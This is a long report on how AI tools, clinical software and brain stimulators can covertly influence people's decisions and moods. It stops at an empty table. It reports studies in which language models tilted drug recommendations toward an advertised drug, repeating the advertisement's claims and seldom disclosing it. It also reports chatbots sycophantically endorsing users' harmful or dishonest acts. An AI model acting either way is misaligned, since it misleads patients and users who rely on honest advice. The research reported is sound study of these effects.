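No public evidence shows that an advertiser has changed an answer from OpenEvidence, and no known independent test has checked whether one could. Avvenire mentions two outside evaluations. One, from the Mayo Clinic, an OpenEvidence investor, praised the assistant's accuracy on five cases. The other found it less effective than general-purpose models on clinical benchmarks. But even an accurate assistant could favour a sponsor, because it could recommend an acceptable drug every time and still choose the sponsor's more often. A researcher could look for this by asking the same questions before, during and after a drug's advertising campaign, and comparing any change with answers about similar, unadvertised drugs.

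Doctors are unlikely to notice such a preference themselves. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the assistant's sources only when an answer surprised them, and a recommendation for a standard drug wouldn't surprise them.

### What happens when a model reads an advertisement

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested what could happen if the separation failed. Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked 12 general-purpose language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to choose among four named drugs for a described patient. In some runs, a clearly labelled advertisement for one of the drugs came just before the case. The advertisement did not tell the model to recommend anything. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports that the models chose that drug in 35.0% of runs without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations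 of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the advertised drug 36.6% of the time without the advertisement and 71.9% with it. GPT-5.2 went from 34.2% to 37.2%, a rise that could be due to chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no clear effect. For both Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested shifted least. The results can't show why, and the researchers ran the tests in February 2026, so the findings are little help in judging which company's current models are safest.

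The advertisements mostly changed which of several reasonable treatments the models recommended. They did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or plainly worse drugs. This limits the harm to any one patient but makes the influence hard to detect, because someone checking the answers against a clinical guideline would find nothing wrong. When the models explained their choices in their own words, answers that picked the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Only 29.9% disclosed the advertisement.

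The experiment did not use the advertising systems of real chatbots or measure what doctors prescribed, as Inc. Russia points out. It also placed the advertisement directly in the model's input, which OpenEvidence says it doesn't do. The results therefore show why it matters to keep advertisements out of the input, but not that any company has failed to do so. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers suggest developers run each system with and without advertisements and compare the answers. A developer could do this easily, but an outsider would need the company to provide a version with the advertisements switched off.

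### Errors that continue without the AI

A bias can change people's decisions even if nobody paid for it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a made-up disease, "Lindsay Syndrome". Participants classified simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative, and the other half learned the opposite rule.

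Some participants also saw a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample, supposedly from an AI. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Those ten were harder to judge than most, but people could still judge them correctly by looking.

None of the participants were recruited as clinicians. The first experiment used 169 psychology students, who misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples with the AI and 0.7 without it. The second and third recruited 199 and 197 people online and tested what happened when the AI was removed. The table gives the share of misleading samples they got wrong.

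| Order of the task | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In Vicente and Matute's study, people who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also tended to extend the mistake to samples that were exactly half dark and half light, which the AI had never labelled. In another study, adults who judged faces alongside a biased network also began applying its bias to new faces, but the network was still giving answers at the time.

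Practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's wrong advice, as the researchers had expected it would. In the third experiment, participants who had just classified 93% of these samples correctly by themselves got 37% wrong once the AI started advising them, the same rate as people with no such practice. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either, since 58% of the assisted group in the second experiment and 81% of participants in the third said they had detected errors in its advice. Removing the AI roughly halved the errors in the second experiment but made no reliable difference in the third. In the first two experiments, but not the third, people who trusted the AI less made fewer errors, though the researchers asked about trust only afterwards.

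Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, which overstates the evidence because the second phase directly followed the first. Their participants also had no medical knowledge and no patient to harm. The Practice Fusion data cover real doctors over several years but, unlike the experiment, lack random assignment. Both sources suggest that switching off a biased system does not immediately undo its influence.

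### Wrong advice from language models

Clinicians also follow bad advice from AI. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research in which incorrect AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants. They also cite a study by Hammaad Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations changed how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. But Li and Zhou describe research in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and so missed some of the benefit.

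Language models pose a further difficulty because they can explain a wrong answer fluently. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all been trained to use AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors.

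The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and their training should have taught them to check it. But every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the damage. Written cases also leave out much of what might alert a doctor to a mistake, such as examining the patient or asking a colleague. Half the cases in the affected group contained errors, which may be far more than a doctor sees in practice. A lower error rate would do less damage overall, but it might make doctors less watchful. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people repeated more of the AI's errors as the task went on.

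### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

AI can also affect doctors by doing part of their job well. During a colonoscopy, some systems mark possible growths on the live video. Doctors who come to rely on the marks may search less carefully when the system is off.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study measured detection of adenomas, not cancers, though Li and Zhou cite it as evidence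 of worse cancer detection.

A fall of six points could matter to patients, since doctors remove adenomas to prevent cancer. But the study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the system. Patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those done with AI, up from 795. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths whatever software they use.

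If AI was the cause, it would have weakened doctors' habit of searching without biasing them toward a wrong answer, unlike the simulated AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments. This influence would be covert because doctors can't easily notice a growth they didn't find. A trial could separate this effect from the change in workload by randomly assigning some centres to introduce AI, then measuring every doctor's unaided detection rate at intervals.

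### Drafted replies to patients

Some health-record systems now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician can edit, send or discard each draft. This is similar to predictive text, but the patient may act on the reply.

AI-written drafts can change what clinicians write. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen et al., 2024), six cancer doctors answered simulated patients' questions, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The doctors' own replies had a median length of 34 words. Their edited replies had a median of 160, close to the drafts' 169, and were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts contained more explanation and advice on self-care. But the researchers judged that about 7% of the drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited, mostly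 because they were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

Clinicians do not reliably catch such errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with 20 primary care doctors in which four of the 18 drafts contained mistakes. Participants sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and only one doctor addressed all four. In both simulations the doctors knew the patients were invented, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own patients.

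These studies provide more evidence about the content of replies than about their warmth. A longer reply can seem kinder, and a draft may open with a sympathetic sentence that a busy doctor would have left out. The patient then reads sympathy that the doctor approved but didn't write. Whether this is misleading depends partly on whether the doctor agrees with the sentence or just didn't delete it.

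Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured warmth more directly in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations in text-based peer-to-peer mental health support*, a trial with 300 people from the online peer support platform TalkLife. Participants wrote replies to posts from people in distress. Half could ask an AI program for feedback on a draft, and it suggested sentences to add or replace. Their replies scored 19.6% higher on empathy than the other half's, and the gain was 38.9% among people who said they found it difficult to write supportive replies.

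The influence was open, because participants knew that the feedback came from an AI and was meant to make their replies more empathetic, and they could ignore it. The feedback helps someone who wants to comfort a stranger but can't find the words. Software rated the text to produce the main score, so the score measured the empathy people expressed, not what they felt. People from the platform who compared the replies also preferred those written with AI feedback more often than those written without it.

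The researchers did not send these replies to the people who had written the posts, so the trial could not show whether the replies made them feel better. If a platform adopted the program, the supporter would know about the AI, but the person reading the reply would know only if someone told them.

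## Brain stimulators that change mood and impulse

Someone with a brain stimulator has to work out whether a change of mood comes from the device, the illness or a good week. They have no text to check for the device's influence, unlike a doctor, who can reread an AI draft before sending it.

### How deep brain stimulation works

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered generator in the chest. The generator sends short electrical pulses to the electrodes, often more than a hundred a second. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson’s disease* lists the approved uses as Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Surgeons have placed at least 300,000 of these devices, according to an estimate in *Proceedings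 of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026).

Brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease often target the subthalamic nucleus, a structure only a few millimetres across. Different parts of it belong to circuits for movement, thought and emotion, so current meant for one circuit can reach another. A patient who agreed to treatment for stiffness may therefore experience a change in mood as well.

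A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day, but Parkinson's symptoms ease after a dose of medication and return as it wears off. A constant current may be too weak before a dose. After the dose, the current and the drug together may cause dyskinesia (involuntary, often writhing movement). A closed-loop, or adaptive, stimulator measures a brain signal and adjusts the current in response.

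### One cycle of the loop

In February 2025, Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its adaptive system for Parkinson's disease, which the company calls the first in the world (Medtronic, 2025). *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) explains how the system worked in the main trial.

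The electrodes that deliver the pulses also record the electrical activity of nearby cells. In Parkinson's disease, a rhythm of roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, known as beta, tends to be strong when the patient is stiff and slow, and weak when medication or stimulation is working. The device measures the power of this rhythm. In its dual-threshold mode, it then follows a short rule:

- If beta power is above the upper threshold, increase the current.
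- If beta power is between the thresholds, leave the current alone.
- If beta power is below the lower threshold, reduce the current.
- Never go outside the minimum and maximum current that the clinician has set.

Suppose the thresholds are 1.2 and 2.0 in arbitrary units, and the current can vary between 2 and 3 milliamps. The current takes 2.5 minutes to rise from the minimum to the maximum and 5 minutes to fall back, the trial's default times, so it rises by 0.4 milliamps a minute and falls by 0.2. The table shows an invented patient whose medication is wearing off and who takes another dose.

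| Time | Beta power | Current | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 2.4 | 2.3 mA | Starts increasing the current |
| 9:01 | 1.7 | 2.7 mA | Holds it steady |
| 9:40, new dose working | 1.0 | 2.7 mA | Starts reducing the current |
| 9:42 | 1.4 | 2.3 mA | Holds it steady |

Clinicians find each patient's two thresholds by measuring beta power with the patient off medication. They set the current to its minimum and use the average beta power over 30 seconds as the upper threshold, then set the current to its maximum and use the new average as the lower threshold. The other mode has a single threshold and moves the current between its two limits in a quarter of a second.

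This is a complete version of Rosenberg's control loop, in daily use in patients. The clinician sets the target, and the patient knows the device is meant to treat movement. But the loop corrects only what it measures, which is beta power, a measure of movement symptoms. If the extra current at 9:01 also made the patient reckless, nothing in the rule would lower the current in response.

The loop can also respond to the wrong thing. A heartbeat or a sudden movement can contaminate the recording, so the device averages the signal and waits before it reacts. Beta power also falls during sleep and can drift over weeks for unknown reasons. Fleeting and colleagues show a 60-day record in which beta power drifted outside the thresholds, causing the device to set the wrong current.

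### Fixed rules and machine learning

Medtronic's system is called "adaptive" because it adjusts the electrical current, but it follows a rule that stays the same until a clinician changes it. The device doesn't learn from its patient, so it is automatic without being AI in today's sense, much like Practice Fusion's pain alert.

Machine learning is more common in research systems. Fleeting and colleagues describe several:

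- Doris Wang's team used classifiers on the implant to detect when a leg was swinging forward, and changed the current in time with the patient's steps. They tested this in five people.
- Eduardo Moraud's team decoded from brain signals whether a patient was sitting, standing or walking, and tried different stimulation for each in three people.
- In a trial for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a machine-learning model distinguished periods of severe symptoms from other periods. The most useful signals differed from one patient to the next.
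- The company NeuroPace, whose implant responds to epileptic activity, has trained a neural network to sort brain recordings for doctors. It helps them review the data and does not control the stimulation.

A learned rule could respond to signals besides beta power, including signs of mood, and would be harder to inspect. A doctor can read two thresholds from a screen and see why the current rose at 9:00, but may not be able to tell why a classifier with hundreds of inputs raised it.

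### What the Parkinson's trial measured

The main trial of Medtronic's system enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of participants in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode met the performance goal. The goal was to lose no more than two hours a day of well-controlled movement without troublesome dyskinesia, compared with continuous stimulation. The researchers chose the two-hour limit after the trial had begun. The HMP Global Learning Network reports that stimulation caused 60 side effects while clinicians were adjusting the settings. Reprogramming resolved all but one, a case of insomnia.

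These results are reassuring about movement and general safety but less informative about mood and impulse. Stanslaski and colleagues list outcomes including movement, speech, sleep and quality of life. Only a few questions in the quality-of-life questionnaires cover mood, and no dedicated test covers impulsiveness, so a patient who had started gambling could have met the performance goal.

In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, eight patients repeatedly reported their symptoms at home. Their overall well-being improved with adaptive stimulation (p = 0.007), while the improvement in movement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Steadier movement could easily make someone feel better, and so could the hope of benefiting from a new treatment, since the patients knew which mode was on. These data cannot distinguish either explanation from a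 direct effect on mood.

### The patient who chose mania

The clearest cases of altered mood and taste come from older stimulators with constant settings. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had been receiving subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease for three years. He entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation, and a mood stabiliser did not relieve it. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas and serious debts, and could no longer make competent decisions.

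When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but immobile, or in a psychiatric hospital, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they judged him competent, and he chose the psychiatric hospital.

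The case is often presented as a dilemma about consent, but it also shows how hard it can be for a patient to notice a device's effect on him. Mania takes away the insight needed to recognise it. The cause would also have been harder to guess because a patient who has lived with an implant for three years has little reason to suspect it. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that the range of usable settings for the patient's stimulator had narrowed as his disease progressed. A current that was once safe can therefore become harmful without anyone changing it.

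### The patient who discovered Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a much happier change. "Mr. B." had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. Within six months, his score on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident and called himself "Mr. B. II".

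One patient with implanted brain stimulators had never cared much about music, though he had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years played almost nothing else without tiring of it. When his stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he went back to his old favourites without consciously deciding to.

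Mantione and colleagues think this reversal suggests a direct causal link. The reversal is better evidence than a single change after surgery, because the taste came and went with the current. But they report no blinded test in which someone switched the device off without telling him and recorded what he played. The current may also have worked indirectly. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the songs suited his new confidence, which presumably would have faded when the stimulation stopped. They reject the idea that he had swapped one obsession for another, because he enjoyed the music, felt no anxiety beforehand and did not mind going without it.

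The influence was only partly covert, because Mr. B. knew his taste had changed and said that Johnny Cash "goes together with DBS". But when the song first moved him, he could not have known how much of the feeling came from the electrodes rather than the singer.

### Mood and impulse in larger groups

Two patients can't show how often such changes happen. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus in Parkinson's*, a 2024 systematic review, lists the most common psychiatric problems as depression, mania or hypomania (a milder form), psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality. It also cites studies in which patients' impulse control seemed to improve. Cyron (2016), in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders*, stresses that mental side effects are real but notes that large patient series from experienced centres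 tend to report milder ones.

The evidence on how brain stimulation affects gambling is contradictory. *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* describes six people with Parkinson's disease whose pathological gambling went into remission after subthalamic stimulation. However, two of them developed mania after the operation, which made their gambling worse, and three relapsed temporarily while depressed. Other case reports describe people who began gambling, or gambled more, after stimulation started.

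The effect of stimulation may depend on exactly where the current goes and on the patient's state beforehand. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion* links increased risk-taking to the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus, but *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus with deep brain* found less risk-taking overall when researchers briefly stimulated 15 patients during a card game (d = 0.72). Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary work by Michael Fox's team on a circuit linked to depression. Stimulating sites connected to this circuit helped severely depressed people but was followed by depression in people who had not been depressed before.

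Valerie Voon's team then used the card game to test closed-loop stimulation. In earlier work, a slower rhythm called theta had predicted patients' choices about risk. The team recorded each patient's resting theta power and set a threshold about two standard deviations above the average. Whenever theta power crossed it during the game, the device delivered one second of stimulation. The nine patients avoided risk more than they did without stimulation.

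Of the implant studies described here, this one comes closest to a machine that steers decisions, because the loop responded to activity tied to the choice and changed what people chose. The experiment was small and used a card game, and Fleeting and colleagues do not say whether the patients could feel the pulses. A patient with a gambling problem might welcome such a device, but might like it less if it also made them turn down a sensible job offer.

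### Whether relatives notice first

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often a relative notices a change before the patient does, and it probably depends on the change. Mr. B. could report his new taste in music himself. A manic patient may feel better than ever, while a spouse sees the spending and the sleepless nights. Apathy is also easy for patients to miss, because someone who has stopped caring about their hobbies may not care enough to mention it.

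Researchers could ask the patient and a relative the same short questions separately every week, starting before the operation. The dates of the first reports would show who noticed a change in mood or impulse sooner. Relatives would sometimes be wrong, since they are watching someone recover from years of illness and may mistake new independence for recklessness. Their reports would still be valuable because the stimulator does not affect their judgement.

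### When the device is supposed to change mood

Brain stimulators for depression are meant to change mood. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported the first personalised closed-loop treatment, in a single patient whose severe depression had resisted other therapies. They used temporary electrodes to find a brain signal that accompanied her worst symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them. An implant designed for epilepsy then delivered short bursts of stimulation when it detected the signal. She improved quickly, but researchers can't tell from one patient how much of the benefit came from the timing of the bursts, the stimulation itself or the hope the treatment gave her.

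Most of the larger results since then come from devices that stimulate without waiting for a signal. Fleeting and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 172 patients with treatment-resistant depression, whose symptoms improved and stayed better over five years. They also report that response rates rose from about 50% to about 80% when surgeons used maps of each patient's brain connections to choose the target. The figures are encouraging, but depression often varies over time, and a long follow-up without a placebo group can't separate the device's effect from natural recovery.

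Voon's team treated 26 people with depression and found that theta power near one of the electrodes tracked both their depression and brief periods of anxiety. The team presents this signal as a candidate trigger for a closed-loop device, but does not describe a trial in which it controlled the treatment.

A mood-sensing device also needs a target mood, which is harder to choose than a target range of beta power. A patient and doctor can agree that a hand should stop shaking, but it is less obvious how sad someone should be after a funeral, or whether the device should relieve anxiety the night before a dangerous decision. The patient has consented to feeling better, so the influence is open in general, but they may never know that the implant caused a particular moment of calm.

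Stephen Fairclough (2023), in *Neuroadaptive Technology and the Self*, argues that people who use adaptive technology have to ask "was that me?" or "was that you?" He is mostly writing about wearable sensors paired with a screen or some other visible response, which prompts the question. An implant that silently raises its current gives the user no such prompt.

### The dispute over personality

Some patients feel that the device interferes with their control over their actions. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) quotes people with Parkinson's disease who said after surgery "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll". Richter also cites Françoise Baylis, who sees a threat to agency when a person's actions result from direct manipulation of the brain instead of their own beliefs and intentions.

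In 2018, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen challenged this literature after a large review. They argued that ethicists had published more and more about changes to personality, identity and autonomy, but very few studies had examined patients directly, so much of the debate rested on speculation and single cases. They called for better research and did not conclude that patients were imagining these changes.

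Richter's discussion supports part of their complaint. Felicitas Kraemer and Walter Glannon wrote about the same patient, but Kraemer treated the case as a question of authenticity (whether the patient was being himself) and Glannon as a question of autonomy. Richter points out that Kraemer's conclusions depended on one patient's testimony. If two philosophers can describe the same evidence as different problems, we can't learn much about how many people have changed by counting papers about "personality change".

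Other patients describe the opposite experience. Fleeting and colleagues report a study in which people with Parkinson's disease said stimulation had restored personal qualities they valued. A woman who becomes sociable again after years of illness has changed since last year, but perhaps not from the person she was at forty. Personality tests taken just before and just after surgery would show the same change whether stimulation had restored her earlier personality or given her a new one.

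Gilbert and colleagues persuasively criticise claims that stimulation commonly turns people into someone else, but they don't show that such changes are rare, because there are too few studies to establish the rate. The robot remarks are also a poor guide to covert influence, because those patients had noticed that something felt foreign. The Dutch patient's mania was more dangerous because he could not recognise it as a problem, and a questionnaire about alienation might have missed him.

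Richter proposes dividing autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels, and argues that a device can take over lower-level tasks without threatening a patient's moral autonomy. The argument works well for beta power, since few people want to manage their own muscle stiffness minute by minute. It is weaker for the card game because a person's willingness to take risks affects their considered choices, and a device could alter those choices while handling what looks like a low-level task.

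### Disease, drugs or current

Even when a patient has clearly changed, it can be hard to say why. *Attempted Suicide in a Parkinsonian Patient Treated with DBS of the VIM* notes that Parkinson's disease and its drugs can cause the same behavioural changes attributed to stimulation. Drugs that imitate dopamine can lead to gambling, and doctors often reduce them after successful surgery, so gambling may stop because of the lower dose. Two patients in *Emerging Interventions in Behavioral Addictions* stopped gambling within two months of starting stimulation, but their doctors had also cut their medication sharply.

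Reducing the drugs can also make some patients apathetic or depressed. The operation makes a tiny injury where the electrodes go in, which the 2024 review suggests may contribute to psychiatric symptoms. The disease also continues to progress. A simple comparison of patients before surgery and a year after it can't separate the effects of these causes.

Some study designs can separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease and medication. The main Parkinson's trial kept medication stable while it compared kinds of stimulation. In the card-game experiments, researchers switched stimulation on for a second at a time, too briefly for the disease or drug dose to change much. This makes the laboratory evidence that current affects risk-taking stronger than most of the clinical evidence, despite the small number of patients. However, one second of stimulation may have a different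 effect from three years of it.

For slower changes, researchers could keep drug doses fixed and alternate real settings with weaker ones for several weeks, without telling the patient or the person rating their mood which was active. This is more difficult in practice, because patients with Parkinson's disease quickly notice when their stiffness returns, and keeping them on a poor setting for long would be hard to justify.

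### Safeguards in the clinic

The most basic safeguard is to limit the current. In the Parkinson's trial, clinicians set the maximum below the level that caused side effects and the minimum at a level that still controlled symptoms. Adaptive stimulation could then vary only within a range the patient had already tolerated. Fleeting and colleagues reported that this range averaged just 0.6 milliamps in the study of eight patients. But clinicians find the limits during short visits, when a growing taste for risk is much harder to notice than a tingling hand. The Dutch patient's margin narrowed, which is a reason to recheck the limits as the disease progresses.

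Stimulator logs help clinicians reconstruct what happened when a patient's mood or behaviour changes. Medtronic's device stores ten-minute averages of the brain signal for up to 60 days, alongside the current it delivered. A patient can also press a button to record 30 seconds of brain activity during an event such as dyskinesia. If a relative reports three days of strange behaviour, the clinician can check whether the current rose before the behaviour started. The log doesn't record mood, so someone has to report when it changed.

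Participants in the trial could pause the adaptive mode whenever they felt it wasn't working and return to their earlier continuous settings. This protects people who notice a problem, but a manic patient may not want to switch back, so it matters that someone else can ask the clinic to review the settings.

Switching stimulation off briefly can reveal its effects, as happened by accident when Mr. B.'s batteries ran flat. The test is simple but unpleasant for anyone whose symptoms return at once, and a mood that took weeks to develop may outlast a short test. Lowering the current in steps may be more tolerable, though a negative result would be less convincing.

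*Selecting deep brain stimulation or infusion therapies in advanced Parkinson's disease* (2013) recommends a neuropsychiatric assessment before treatment, and continued monitoring afterwards for people with a psychiatric history. The first assessment provides a baseline and should probably include a relative's account of the patient's spending, sleep and temper. Monitoring only people with a psychiatric history saves effort but would miss someone whose first episode comes three years after treatment begins.

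Advance instructions address who decides once the patient's judgement has changed. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* warns that excitement can make patients too optimistic about treatment and depression can make them too pessimistic. Before surgery, a patient could write down which changes they would not accept, whom the clinic should listen to, and how much movement they would give up to keep a clear head. The document should allow for a change of mind, because people can't fully imagine being bedridden. The Dutch patient chose after experiencing both conditions, and many people would have guessed his choice wrongly.

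### Who sets the target

No AI-controlled stimulator is known to have steered a patient to serve someone else's interests. The documented changes in mood, impulse and taste look like side effects, and the Dutch patient's and Mr. B.'s devices did not adjust themselves. The theta experiment changed decisions on purpose, but it was research into treatment.

A milder drift could happen without any bad intention. In the Parkinson's trial, participants who tolerated both adaptive modes helped choose which one to keep, and Bronte-Stewart, who led the trial, reported in a conference abstract that 44 of 45 chose to continue with adaptive stimulation. Asking patients what they prefer is good medicine, but they might prefer a setting because it also made them slightly euphoric. A company that tuned its devices to satisfaction scores would then gradually favour settings that cause euphoria. There is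 no evidence that this has happened. A manufacturer could check by measuring mood and impulsiveness separately from satisfaction whenever it compares settings.

Patients also depend on the manufacturer in a way chatbot users don't. Fleeting and colleagues describe people who benefit from experimental implants and then face losing them because insurers won't pay for maintenance or the company stops making parts. These patients can't easily refuse a software update, even if it changes which moods the device corrects.

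## Chatbots used for emotional support

A chatbot is easier to refuse than a brain stimulator because the user can close the app. But people ask chatbots about their marriages, their friends and their own state of mind, often when nobody else is available to give a second opinion.

People use three kinds of chatbots for emotional support. Developers design therapy chatbots to treat symptoms such as depression. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a friend or romantic partner, and their makers usually earn more when users stay longer. General chatbots such as ChatGPT do many other tasks, such as writing code and explaining tax forms, but users also bring them personal troubles, whether or not the company planned for it. A good result for a therapy chatbot is therefore weak evidence that a companion app or a general chatbot is safe.

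Many people now use chatbots for emotional support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites nationally representative surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes every week.

### What Therabot achieved

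*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned some participants to use Therabot and the rest to a waiting list.

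Symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating improved more in people who used the chatbot Therabot than in people on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants felt they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

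The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is a weak control. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated yet, and they miss out on the attention and hope that come with any new treatment. The trial therefore shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but not that it was as good as a therapist or better than a self-help book with daily reminders. The finding about trust doesn't show that Therabot was as good as a therapist either, because no participants were assigned to a human therapist. People who answer an advertisement for a chatbot study may also be more willing than most patients to confide in a machine.

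The Mental Elf summarises three reasons the researchers suggest for Therabot's success: it drew on established psychotherapies, people could use it at any hour, and generative AI let it hold open-ended, personal conversations. The trial tested all three together, so it can't show which mattered.

Therabot's influence was largely open, because participants had signed up to feel better and knew the chatbot was meant to help them. Heinz and colleagues distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which they describe as engaging but neither trained nor evaluated for treating clinical symptoms.

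Companion chatbots may ease loneliness for a while. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, perhaps because the researchers' daily check-ins felt caring, but on most days it was lower among people who had just used the chatbot. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so people can misjudge a chatbot's effect on them even when that effect is good.

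### Advice after a quarrel

Feeling supported is not always good for a person's relationships. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he shouted at his sister for arriving late. If it replies that his frustration was completely justified, he may feel better but be less likely to call her.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence so far on whether an AI system can reduce people's concern for others, since the studies of emotion-reading software measured only how people judged faces. The paper, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments on people, two of which had appeared in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

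The researchers first checked how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 language models requests for personal advice, accounts of quarrels, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying an old supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than people did.

The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, and the researchers chose only posts where readers had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. Random guessing would have produced about the same result, because the models had to answer either "in the wrong" or "not in the wrong", so the open-ended requests for advice are better evidence of flattery. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

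In the first two experiments on people, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the first experiment, some replies were warm and others machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them.

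The third experiment was more realistic. Each of its 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction to treat the participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves so that it wouldn't happen again. The researchers averaged these three ratings into one score. They also measured moral trust, meaning how truthful, considerate and well-meaning participants found the adviser, on a scale from 0 to 7.

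The table shows the estimated difference between people who received the flattering replies and people who received the critical ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair | Moral trust in the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
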